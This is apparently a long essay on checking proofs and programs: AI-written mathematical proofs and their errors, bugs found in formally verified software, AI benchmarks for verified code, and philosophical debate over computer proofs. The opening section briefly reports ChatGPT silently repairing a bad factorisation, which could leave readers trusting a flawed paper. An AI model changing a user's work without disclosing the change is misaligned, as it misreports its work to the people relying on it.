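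Formalising a published proof can reveal mistakes that its readers missed. In 2023 the mathematician Terence Tao was formalising one of his own papers when he found an easily repaired error, an expression that divided by zero in one small case. The start-up Math, Inc. has used an AI system called Gauss to formalise Maryna Viazovska's proofs about packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. For the 24-dimensional proof, Gauss had only the published paper and produced about 120,000 lines of Lean. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work* reports that the company's systems can find and correct minor errors in papers. This helps mathematicians if the system lists its changes. Otherwise, they may take the formal proof as confirmation of a paper that contains a mistake, as could have happened when ChatGPT silently repaired a bad factorisation.

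### AI proofs in prose

Referees rarely have time to check every line of a paper, so they also judge it by how it is written. Tao says in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, and would emphasise the wrong things. So an expert could dismiss many bad papers quickly. "But AI has broken that signal," he says. AI can write a wrong argument in the same confident, professional style as a right one, so the expert has to find the bad step.

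Bad writing can also lead readers to dismiss a correct proof. Roland Bauerschmidt, of New York University, said that some of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 were so badly written that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Some of those manuscripts may contain correct proofs.

Reading can still work well when experts want to do it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model produced a counterexample to a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians expected the largest possible number to grow only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+c) such pairs, where c is a fixed number above zero. On the day of the announcement, five mathematicians published a short version of the proof that they had checked themselves, and one of them later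 worked out an explicit value for c. Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with the long dispute over Connes's conjecture, where OpenAI supplied a Lean proof but no comparable group of experts had publicly explained the result.

Five experts can't do this for hundreds of papers at once. Of the 719 main results left in OpenAI's October collection, 419 had no Lean version. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the changes included repaired proofs and corrected claims.

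It isn't clear who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

At the end of November the number of withdrawals was still three. This number is hard to interpret because it depends on how many people have looked as well as on how many errors there are. Andrew Sutherland, who later checked the Riemann proof, expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and thought seven were relevant. Only one of those seven had a formal proof. The list of abstracts alone was about 40 pages long.

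Kallel and El Louadi describe the shortage of readers with a formula. If the experts in a field can spare *H* hours a year, and a competent audit of one result takes *a* hours, they can audit at most *H/a* results a year, however many the AI systems produce. They had formal proofs in mind, where the audit covers only the statement and its definitions. For a proof in prose, *a* is larger because the reader has to check the whole argument. At 40 hours each, the 419 unformalised results would take more than eight years of full-time work. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

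### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI took more care with its Yang–Mills proof. Its models finished a prose version on 9 September, and the company waited for the Lean version, which was ready on 16 October. It then gave the material to a committee of five physicists, who said they wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on publishing its results called for immediate release.

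In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said on 3 November that the committee was comparing the formal definitions and statements with the standard ones, and the Lean proof with the prose. The committee didn't try to settle the matter by reading all 1,147 pages. A week later, it said it was satisfied. It published the Lean version, about a million lines long, but held back the prose. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the committee's admission that they "do not claim to fully understand" the proof. The proof establishes only that the theory exists and leaves the other half of the Millennium Prize problem open.

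On 25 November the committee released the rest of the material, including the prose proof, and described two faults that its checks had found and that Lean couldn't have detected. The formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that the submission didn't properly credit the earlier work it was based on.

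### Which errors each check catches

Readers are worst at finding mistakes in long calculations. De Millo and colleagues describe an American and a Japanese team of topologists who announced contradictory results about the same object. The teams exchanged proofs, and although each had every reason to look hard for a mistake in the other's, neither found one. A third team then obtained the American result by a different proof, and the Japanese team began re-examining its own. The experts knew that at least one proof was wrong, but they had to rely on something close to a majority vote to decide which. If both teams had written formal proofs with the same definitions, a sound checker would have rejected at least one and shown where it failed.

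People overlook sign errors, missing cases and accidental divisions by zero because the surrounding steps look routine, while a checker applies the same rules to line 9,000,000 as to line 1. A machine check is much safer than reading for catching mistakes in the steps of an argument, even allowing for soundness bugs in the checker.

Readers are better at noticing that a theorem is too weak, that a definition is odd or that a result isn't new. A reader saw that the constant in Flyspeck's formal statement could depend on the arrangement of spheres. Readers can also expose a bad proof that a checker has accepted, as Kiran Gopinathan did with the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. A reader who finds a mistake may be able to save part of the argument, as Heawood did with Kempe's.

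A referee with a week to spend on an AI-written paper should therefore ask for a formal proof and spend the week checking its statement and definitions. If there is no formal proof, she has to check the argument itself, and for many of these papers a week won't be long enough.

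## What can still go wrong in a program that has been proved correct?

Testing a program that has been proved correct can show which mistakes the proof ruled out and which it missed. Researchers have done this with compilers, databases and compression software. They found faults in nearly every case, but mostly in parts the proofs didn't cover.

### What a program proof states

*P3* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a program that finds the largest number in a list. Its specification has two parts. The precondition, which limits the permitted inputs, is that the list isn't empty. The postcondition, which the output must satisfy, is that the result is in the list and no number in the list is larger.

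Suppose the program reads the list from left to right and stores the largest number it has read so far. The proof uses an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the run: here, that the stored number is one of those already read and none of them is larger. This is true after the first number. When the program reads another number, it keeps the larger of that number and the stored one, so the invariant is still true. When the list ends, whatever its length, the program has read every number, and the invariant is then the same as the postcondition.

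A program proof establishes that, in some model of the machine, the output satisfies the postcondition whenever the input satisfies the precondition. The model is a set of rules for what each instruction does. Unlike a theorem about whole numbers, which needs no such model, a theorem about a program is useful only if the real machine follows those rules.

Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* contains a prose proof of a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the midpoint, (low + high)/2. In 2006 Joshua Bloch, who had written the binary search in Java's standard library, reported that his program and Bentley's had the same fault. If the list has more than about a billion items, low + high can be too big for a 32-bit integer and wrap around, as the product in `sumTo` did. The fault survived in Java for nearly a decade because no test used a large enough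 input, according to Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*. Bentley's proof would have failed at the midpoint calculation if it had modeled integers as 32-bit.

### Fetzer's objection

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that no proof can guarantee how a program will perform. He pointed out that "program" can mean either an abstract set of instructions or a physical process in a machine. A proof about a program starts from rules for what each instruction does. These rules are true by definition for an abstract machine, so the proof is conclusive there, but for a physical machine they are claims about how circuits behave, which only experience can support.

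The same gap appears whenever people apply mathematics to physical things. Two plus two is four, but two litres of water and two litres of alcohol make slightly less than four litres of mixture. In Fetzer's view, a proof can show at most that a running program's output will meet the specification if the machine follows the rules.

Ten computer scientists, including Nancy Leveson, wrote an angry letter to the journal, saying that Fetzer had misrepresented the purpose of program verification. Its practitioners already knew that their proofs were about models. Engineers' calculations for a bridge also describe an idealised bridge, and nobody considers them useless.

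We can also prove some of the rules. If someone proves the compiler correct, we no longer have to assume that it works, and the same goes for the design of the processor. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* shows how far one person could take this in 2026 with a team of AI agents. The Lean kernel checked the link from the specification to parts of the circuit design, and SAT solvers compared later versions of the circuit. But in the design submitted on 10 August, only 288 of the 902 flip-flops, which each store one bit, came from parts that the kernel had checked. Agents wrote the hardware code for the other 614. The project also treats semiconductor physics as outside the scope of any proof.

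Fetzer was right that some assumptions about the physical world always remain. But people have to test proved programs to find out how often those assumptions are false, and whether a proved program is more reliable than an unproved one.

### CompCert and random testing

A faulty compiler can turn a correct program into a wrong one. CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program requires. When researchers first tested it heavily, the proof didn't cover the front end, which reads the C text and translates it into a simpler form.

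In 2011 Xuejun Yang and three colleagues at the University of Utah published results from Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Nobody knows what a random program should output, so they compiled each one with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. This works only if the rules of C allow a single answer, so Csmith avoids the many constructs that allow more than one.

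The Utah team tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*). The cases where CompCert silently produced wrong code came from its unproved front end. Another problem was in the model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field, and the proof didn't exclude this mistake because the model had no limit on the number's size.

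Yang and his colleagues tested compilers with random programs and found no bugs in CompCert's proved optimisation passes, although they found bugs in the optimisation passes of every other compiler. They also ran tests on a later version of CompCert for about six years of processor time and never found it generating wrong code. CompCert does fewer optimisations than its better-known rivals, so there are fewer places where a bug could occur. Even so, the difference between CompCert and the other compilers is unusually good evidence that the proof helped.

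### Three verified distributed systems

Fonseca and colleagues studied three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, that keep copies of the same data on several computers. This is hard to program because messages can arrive late, twice or not at all, and any computer may crash. Each system had a machine-checked proof and between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code.

Researchers spent more than eight months reading the code of software that had been proved correct and testing it, partly with a tool that duplicated and reordered network messages and interrupted writes to disk. They found 16 bugs.

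| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication code | 5 | A client could hide extra commands inside a request |
| Disk code | 3 | A server damaged its old backup before the new one was safe |
| Handling of size and memory limits | 3 | A server ran out of memory while helping another to catch up |
| Specification | 2 | The specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
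| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| The proved protocols | 0 | |

Fonseca and colleagues count the first eleven as bugs in the "shim layer", which connects the proved program to the network, the disk and the rest of the computer. IronFleet had the least unproved code, and they found no bugs in its shim layer.

One of the crashes happened inside a function generated from proved code. The function made a list of the requests that another server had missed, and it ran out of stack memory if there were more than about 500,000. The proof did not cover stack memory, and the function would have returned the right list if it had had enough.

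The specification bugs caused no wrong results, but they meant that verification could miss a serious mistake. IronFleet did detect duplicate requests, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch this off, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission from the specification and didn't consider it a bug, because they defined the property they were proving more narrowly. A user who didn't know this could easily have expected more from the system.

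The faulty verification tool was more alarming. It read only the verifier's first message, so it missed a later one reporting that the prover had crashed. When that happened, it accepted every program, including programs with false assertions. A simple test that gave the tool a false claim and checked for an error would have caught this.

One year of bug reports for four well-known unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals directly, since the unverified systems had far more features and users. But they searched specifically for protocol bugs in the proved systems and found none. They explain that a proved part can violate its intended specification only if the program contains a mistake and another mistake, in the specification or verifier, hides it.

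Their testing toolkit could detect 13 of the 16 bugs without testing the proved code. It concentrated on the few hundred lines where proved and unproved code met.

### What the seL4 proof assumes

The best-known proved program is probably seL4, an operating-system kernel. An operating-system kernel controls which programs can use the processor and memory, and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and his colleagues completed a proof in Isabelle that seL4's 8,700 lines of C meet their specification. The proof rules out common kinds of fault, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

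It also came with a list of assumptions:

- The C compiler translates the code correctly.
- About 600 lines of hand-written assembly code are right.
- The code that starts the kernel leaves it in the expected state.
- The operations that manage the processor's caches and address tables work as intended.
- The hardware behaves as the model says, and other devices don't write to memory behind the processor's back.

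In 2013 researchers removed the assumption about the compiler for one version of seL4 by using automatic tools to prove that the compiled code matched the C. A compiler bug could no longer go unnoticed in the parts they checked. The other assumptions are harder to remove. Since 2014, for example, researchers have known about Rowhammer, an attack that reads certain rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits change in neighbouring rows. No theorem about seL4's code can rule this out, because the proof assumes that memory keeps what the program wrote.

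Even a correct specification may leave out something users care about. A later proof showed that seL4 can prevent one program from reading another's data, but it didn't cover timing, and a program can sometimes work out a secret from how long an operation takes.

### A proved compression program

The Lean version of zlib, which an AI system translated and proved correct, also had faults that its theorem didn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment in April 2026 in which a programmer gave the code to a Claude agent to attack. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't give up because the code was already proved.

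The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours (105,823,818 runs in all), wrote 48 malicious files by hand, and found two faults.

One bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives, for which nobody had written a specification. An archive records the size of each compressed file inside it, and the program used this figure without checking it against the archive's actual size. A 156-byte archive that recorded a size of several billion gigabytes could therefore make the program run out of memory and crash.

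The other fault was in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime requests n + 24 bytes of memory, including 24 for its own records. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and copies in as much of the file as it can read, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. The fault affected every version of Lean up to that point.

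The agent found no misuse of memory in the program's own code. This is a good result, but it is weak evidence for the theorem that decompression recovers the original data. The fuzzers and checking tools mainly detect crashes and memory errors, and Lean's type system prevents many of those even in programs that nobody has proved correct. A test of the theorem itself would have to compress data, decompress it and compare the result with the original.

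A later version of the theorem, shown on June 2026 slides from Lean, covers any data up to a maximum output size that the user sets, instead of only data below one gibibyte.

### A processor design with a missing step

A proof may also miss a fault by assuming that the inputs that trigger it never occur. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced that it and another company had verified 62 instructions of SP1 Hypercube in Lean. SP1 produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly on a RISC-V processor, a widely used standard design. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes what happened when someone ran the standard RISC-V tests on SP1.

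SP1 failed the test for JALR, an instruction that makes a program jump to a new address. JALR is supposed to add two numbers and then set the last binary digit of the sum to zero. If the sum is 1,001, the program should jump to address 1,000. SP1 skipped the second step and then required the address to be divisible by 4, so it rejected 1,001.

The Lean theorem for JALR assumed that the sum was divisible by 4 before the last digit was changed. The missing step makes no difference under that assumption, so the theorem was true even though the design was wrong. The damage was limited, because SP1 failed on some valid programs but didn't accept false results, and compilers rarely produce such jumps. Succinct fixed the fault after Gunton and his colleagues reported it.

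Alex Hicks then used an AI system to audit the other theorems. One assumed that the same entry in a table was both 0 and 1, so it proved nothing about the instruction. Four instructions that load two or four bytes had specifications for loading one byte. All the theorems about loading were also unfinished and relied on `sorry`. Altogether, 51 of the 62 instructions had complete, correct proofs. The audit didn't show that the other 11 were faulty. The instruction with the contradictory assumptions, for example, turned out to be right, and its proof was easy to repair.

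### AI-written code on Verina

AI systems now write programs and proofs together. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 189 small programming tasks in Lean, each with a specification and tests. The best general-purpose model at the time, OpenAI's o3, wrote code that passed the tests on 72.6 per cent of tasks, but completed only 4.9 per cent of the proofs when given one attempt at each.

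Amrollahi and colleagues later measured the gap with newer models. Each model wrote a program from the specification. If the program passed the tests, the model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and, if those failed, another 50 to prove it incorrect.

| Model | Passed the tests | Proved correct | Proved wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 142 of 189 | 29 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 136 of 189 | 35 | 0 |

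Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the other 113 programs from Claude are probably right, and neither model proved that any program that passed its tests was wrong. The gap mainly shows that proofs were harder to produce than programs. *WybeCoder* (2026) similarly found that, with repeated attempts, the share of tasks with a program that passed its tests rose quickly towards 100 per cent, while the share with a proof rose much more slowly.

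By August 2026 AI agents were doing much better. Li and colleagues allowed each agent up to $30 and three hours per task, and counted a task as solved only if the agent produced both a suitable program and a complete proof. With ordinary tools, four models solved between 59 and 72 per cent of Verina. When the agents planned the proof before writing the program, they solved between 72 and 77 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, since the agents had different tools and budgets, but the old gap clearly no longer describes what AI systems can do on small tasks.

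Planning helps because one program can be much harder to prove correct than another that gives the same answers. A short program for finding the largest number may use a library function that needs a more general invariant, while a slightly longer one can follow the specification step by step. Tasks based on real software libraries, where several functions have to work together, remained much harder, and the best score on them was 22 per cent.

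In October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reported that agents had proved every theorem in another benchmark, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. The team verifies code for customers, so it has an interest in the result, but Lean's kernel checked all the proofs. The team doesn't yet know how well this will work on customers' code, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

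*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) reports that agents produced verified improvements to existing programs for 156 of Verina's 189 tasks, each with a proof that the new program was equivalent to the original. Such a proof rules out new mistakes in the output, but any mistakes in the original's output remain.

As proofs become easier to produce, bad specifications become a bigger part of the problem. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used three AI systems to audit CLEVER, a benchmark similar to Verina. They judged 80 of its 161 reference specifications arguably wrong, although the benchmark's creators had accepted all of them. They say "arguably" because some descriptions of what a program should do have more than one reasonable reading.

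Tests can help here too. One of Verina's tasks is to remove an item from a list. If the program has to remove the 3 from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the specification should accept 1, 2, 4, 5 and reject 1, 2, 4. Li and colleagues did this on a larger scale. They deliberately altered real programs, as in mutation testing, and their specifications rejected 98.6 per cent of the altered versions.

### What testing and proof can each do

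In this table, "proof" means a proof that one program meets its specification, checked by a sound kernel.

| Type of error | Can testing find it? | Does the proof exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Output that violates the specification on a permitted input | Yes, if a test happens to use such an input | Yes, if the machine follows the model |
| Fault on an input that the precondition rules out | Yes, if the tests include such inputs | No |
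| Missing or mistaken requirement in the specification | Yes, if the tester knows what the program should do | No |
| Fault in unproved code around the program | Yes, and this is a good place to concentrate tests | No |
| Number too large for the machine | Yes, with large enough inputs | Only if the model limits the size of numbers |
| Running out of time or memory | Often, under heavy use | Only if the proof covers time and memory |
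| Fault in the compiler or runtime | Sometimes | Only if there is a proof for that part too |
| Verification tool that wrongly reports success | Yes, by giving it false claims | No |
| Secret revealed by timing | Sometimes, by careful measurement | Only if the specification and model cover timing |
| Hardware fault | Sometimes, though rare random errors are easy to miss | No |

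## Is belief in an unread proof mathematical knowledge or empirical evidence?

Most people who now believe the Riemann hypothesis trust a report that several programs accepted a proof of it. Philosophers disagree about what kind of knowledge these people have. Knowledge is *a posteriori*, or empirical, if its justification depends on observation or experiment, and *a priori* if it doesn't. Someone who works through the proof that two even numbers have an even sum knows the result a priori. Mathematics is the standard example of a priori knowledge, and the argument over whether a computer proof can provide such knowledge began with the four-colour theorem.

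### How Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem

Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem failed for countries with five neighbours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken repaired it in 1976 by replacing that case with well over a thousand others.

Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours, and considered one with as few countries as possible. Four colours are then enough for any smaller map. They looked for a list of small arrangements of countries, called configurations. The list had to be *unavoidable*, meaning that every map of the relevant kind contains at least one configuration from the list. Each configuration also had to be *reducible*, meaning that a smallest five-colour map can't contain it. Such a list would rule out a smallest five-colour map, and therefore any map that needs five colours.

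They found unavoidable lists by a method called discharging. Give each country with k neighbours a charge of 6 − k. It follows from a formula of Euler's that the charges add up to 12. Kempe had correctly shown that every country in a smallest five-colour map has at least five neighbours, so only countries with exactly five have a positive charge. Now let each of these pass 1/5 of a unit to every neighbour that has seven or more neighbours of its own. The total is still 12, so some country must end up with a positive charge. Consider each type of country in turn:

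- A country with five neighbours gives everything away unless one of those neighbours has only five or six.
- A country with six neighbours starts at 0 and receives nothing.
- A country with seven neighbours starts at −1, so it must receive charge from at least six of them. The seven form a ring around it, so two of the six must be next to each other, and each of those has five neighbours.
- A country with eight neighbours starts at −2 and receives at most 8/5, and countries with more neighbours do even worse.

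Every such map therefore contains a country with five neighbours next to one with five or six. This proves that these two configurations form an unavoidable list, but neither is reducible. Appel and Haken needed much more complicated rules for moving the charge. They modified the rules about 500 times and analysed some 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand.

The proof used a computer to show that configurations were reducible. If we remove a configuration from a smallest map that needs five colours, we can colour the rest with four. That colouring may not extend to the missing countries, but swaps like Kempe's may change the surrounding colours until it does. In the simplest method, the program goes through every possible colouring of the ring of countries around the configuration and checks that the missing countries can always be coloured, after swaps if necessary.

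The proof of the four color theorem that Appel and Haken described in 1977 relied on 1,482 configurations. *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (Cook, 2026) gives 1,834, the size of an earlier list. The whole project used 1,200 hours on three computers. The journal's referees checked the discharging from the authors' notes, but they ran their own program to check the reductions.

*Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) repeats Appel's recollection that the audience at an early talk on the proof split by age. People over 40 couldn't believe that a computer proof was correct, and people under 40 couldn't believe that 700 pages of hand calculations were. The younger people had some reason for doubt, because in the 1980s an engineering student, Ulrich Schmidt, found an error in the discharging, which had been done by hand. Appel and Haken corrected it and maintained that it had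 never threatened the result.

Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof of the four colour theorem in the 1990s, though it still used a computer. It needed only 633 configurations, according to *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time* (Calude, 2001). In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a formal proof in Coq (now Rocq). He wrote the program for testing reducibility in Coq's own language, proved the program correct and had Coq's kernel run it. Nobody has yet proved the theorem without a computer, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler’s Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*.

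### Tymoczko's argument

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had come to know the four-colour theorem in a new way. He didn't claim that it was doubtful. His argument, as Secco and Pereira reconstruct it, goes roughly like this:

1. A mathematical proof is convincing, surveyable and formalizable.
2. The proof of the four-colour theorem is convincing and formalizable, but nobody can survey it, because checking the computer's calculations would take more than a lifetime.
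3. Mathematicians fill this gap by trusting the computer, and that trust depends on "a complex set of empirical factors".
4. The proof therefore includes an experiment, and we know the theorem only a posteriori.

Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians who accepted the theorem had changed what they meant by "proof". He also thought that mathematics could no longer claim more certainty than natural science. Earlier critics of the view that mathematics is a priori, such as Mill and Quine, had started from general philosophical views. McEvoy (2022), in *Revisiting ‘The New 4CT Problem’*, points out that Tymoczko's challenge came instead from something mathematicians had done.

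The weak point in the argument is the word "surveyable". Secco and Pereira show that Tymoczko sometimes uses it to mean that a proof can be taken in as a whole, and sometimes that it can be checked step by step. People can take in the four-colour proof as a whole, because its overall plan fits in a few paragraphs, but they can't check all the reductions.

The computer proof of the four colour theorem has 1,482 cases. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, joke that this number shouldn't exhaust anyone's patience, since the mobile game Candy Crush Saga has 17,495 levels. But a single case can be enormous. The largest configurations have a ring of 14 countries, which has 199,291 possible colourings, even if we count colourings that differ only by swapping colours throughout as the same.

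No one can yet explain the overall argument of the Riemann proof properly, which makes it harder to survey than the 1976 proof of the four-color theorem. But its individual steps are easier to inspect, because they are all in a file where anyone can look them up. Tymoczko complained that no computer had ever printed out the complete proof that the four-color configurations were reducible. The 1976 program reported only the outcome for each one.

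### Does a proof have to be surveyable?

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. He argued that we survey proofs to find out whether they are correct. If a student can't follow a good mathematician's proof, nobody concludes that it is a proof in some new sense. In Teller's view, the same holds for a computer's proof that no mathematician can follow. We may reasonably worry that it contains a mistake, but if it doesn't, it is a proof in the ordinary sense.

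Womack (1993), in *The Crucial Role of Proof*, defends a similar position and adds that the properties on Tymoczko's list often conflict. For example, making a proof formal usually makes it longer and harder to survey.

Teller seems to be right about what a proof is, but that answers only half of Tymoczko's argument. Suppose someone hands you a sealed envelope that contains a valid proof of Goldbach's conjecture. You have a proof in the ordinary sense, but to know that the conjecture is true, you would also need some reason to believe that the proof is valid. For the four-colour and Riemann proofs, that reason is what a computer reported, and Tymoczko could accept everything Teller says and still call that reason empirical.

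Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in the same year that this was not new. Many traditional proofs include calculations, and anyone who relies on a calculation assumes that whoever did it made no mistake. A mathematician who multiplies two ten-digit numbers on paper relies on her attention and on having copied the digits correctly. If trusting a machine's arithmetic makes a proof partly empirical, trusting hers does too. Detlefsen and Luker accepted that many traditional proofs are therefore partly empirical, as the proof of the four-colour theorem is.

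Other philosophers tried to separate how we know a theorem from how sure we can be of it. Dag Prawitz, whose view Secco and Pereira discuss, agreed with Tymoczko that we know computer-proved theorems only a posteriori, but thought that a computer's report that it has found a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's. Swart (1980), who had worked on a computer proof of the four-colour theorem, held that all mathematical truths are a priori however people reach them. He nevertheless proposed putting such results in a new category, "agrograms", between conjectures and theorems. Calling the truth itself a priori doesn't settle much, though, because someone can learn an a priori truth, such as that a large number is prime, by looking it up in a printed table.

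Kai-Yee Wong objects to the argument, shared by Tymoczko, Detlefsen and Luker, that relying on a computer for a proof makes the resulting knowledge empirical. Experience can make knowledge possible without justifying it. You need working eyes to read Euclid, for example, but "my eyes are working" isn't a premise in any of his proofs. If a computer can play a similar role, relying on one needn't make the knowledge empirical.

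### Trusting memory, other people and computers

Wong draws on Tyler Burge, who applied this idea to computer proofs in 1998. Duede and Davey (2025), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, explain Burge's view with the example of memory. Halfway through a long proof, a mathematician needs a lemma and remembers having proved it yesterday. Burge thinks she is entitled to rely on her memory without testing it first, unless she has a reason to distrust it. Her justification for the lemma is the reasoning she remembers, not empirical evidence about her memory, so it is still a priori.

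On this view, a computer that carries out reasoning for us is like memory and unlike a thermometer, which gives us information we could not get by reasoning. Burge had earlier defended a similar entitlement to believe what other people tell us, which would allow one person to learn a theorem a priori from another.

Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord also argued, in 2007, that computers can give us a priori knowledge, but they relied on the difference between finding a proof and checking it. The 1976 proof gave the impression that such results depend on large amounts of specially written software. In Gonthier's version, a mathematician who accepts the result has to trust one small, fixed proof checker, whatever programs helped to find the proof. Arkoudas and Bringsjord argued that this justification isn't fundamentally different from the kind a surveyable proof gives. But they found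 it implausible that anyone could gain a priori knowledge of a theorem just by being told about it.

This disagreement affects most people who believe the Riemann hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland ran several checkers on the proof himself, but almost everyone else has only read that he and others did. On Burge's account, both groups could have a priori knowledge, while on Arkoudas and Bringsjord's, at most the people who ran a checker could.

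### An opaque prover and a transparent checker

Duede and Davey extend Burge's argument to AI. Appel and Haken understood their program well enough to say, at any moment, which case it was working on and what it was doing. A neural network isn't transparent in this way. Suppose somebody trains one to recognise four-colourable graphs, and it never makes a mistake on graphs outside its training data. If it then classifies every graph on Appel and Haken's list as four-colourable, that is strong inductive evidence, but the network hasn't carried out any reasoning that we can recognise as ours.

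(Duede and Davey describe the 1976 program as checking that each configuration could be coloured with four colours. It actually tested whether each was reducible, which is much harder to show. By 1950 mathematicians already knew that four colours were enough for any map with fewer than 36 countries. The mistake doesn't affect their argument.)

If the AI also writes out a formal proof, however, a transparent checker can go through it using rules that people understand and would use themselves. Duede and Davey conclude that we can then know the theorem a priori, even though the AI is opaque and nobody could ever read the proof.

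But an entitlement of Burge's kind lasts only as long as we have no reason for doubt, and the soundness bugs of 2026 are a reason. Someone who knows that Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July can't simply assume in November that the kernel works. She needs to find out whether the developers fixed the bug and whether other checkers agree, and the release notes and log files she reads to do this are empirical evidence.

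Duede and Davey have a possible answer. They accept that Appel and Haken had to test their program, but they think the tests showed only that the machine could do the reasoning, and that the theorem itself rests on that reasoning. One could say the same about the release notes. But on this view, the knowledge is equally a priori whether the checker has passed a few tests or withstood years of attempts to break it, so knowing that it is a priori doesn't help us decide how confident to be.

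Tanswell and Berg reach the opposite conclusion about AI, arguing that proofs from language models can never give proper mathematical justification, however reliable the models become. A model that has used a concept correctly a thousand times may use it differently the next time, and people are bad at watching for rare mistakes. Tanswell and Berg don't think Lean solves the problem, because a model also has to translate the prose proof into Lean. Lean may then approve a proof of a trivial theorem, or of one with an extra assumption, and no one knows how often this happens.

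That is a good objection to using a Lean proof to certify somebody's prose, as the mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper showed. It is much weaker against the Riemann proof. The proof's main statement uses a definition that was in Mathlib long before the proof, so nobody had to trust Claude to translate it. Even if Claude used some concept in a strange way, every step still had to follow from the written definitions.

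Tanswell and Berg also observe that a machine can be subverted, and ask whether anyone could imagine doubting Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes because someone had attacked the equipment. The difference is real, since people can now build false proofs to exploit a particular checker. But Tanswell and Berg accept that the mere possibility of error can't disqualify a justification, because no justification would meet that standard. They quote Kevin Buzzard's remark that "you can choose your level of paranoia". Anyone who distrusts one machine can use another, or write a new checker.

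### What would perfect equipment leave uncertain?

The philosophers mostly compare computer proofs with traditional ones. To compare computer proofs with software tests, we can imagine that the hardware never fails, the compiler has no bugs, the test oracle always gives the right answer, and the proof checker is sound.

Suppose a program takes a 64-bit number and gives the wrong answer on just one of the 2^64 possible inputs. A billion random tests have about a 1-in-18-billion chance of including that input, so the program will almost certainly pass them all, just as a correct program would. Passing the tests is therefore almost no help in telling the two apart, and whether the program is right on every input remains uncertain even if the equipment works perfectly.

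If a perfect checker accepts a proof, the proof covers every case, even if the statement is about infinitely many numbers. Any remaining doubt is about the axioms or the meaning of the statement.

Mathematicians had both kinds of evidence for the Riemann hypothesis. Platt and Trudgian's calculation located trillions of zeros on the critical line, and the Lean proof passed every checker that returned a result. People trust both results partly because they trust computers. If we knew that every computer involved had worked perfectly, the proof would settle the hypothesis, but the calculation would still leave it open.

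### Adding up the doubt about an accepted proof

Real equipment isn't perfect, so how much doubt does an accepted proof leave? We can divide it into parts:

- c is the chance that the proof doesn't really derive the formal statement from the axioms, because of a fault in the checker, compiler or hardware.
- m is the chance that the formal statement doesn't express the claim people have in mind.
- a is the chance that the axioms are inconsistent.

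For a claim like the four-colour theorem, at least one of these things must have happened if the claim is false. So

chance that the claim is false ≤ c + m + a.

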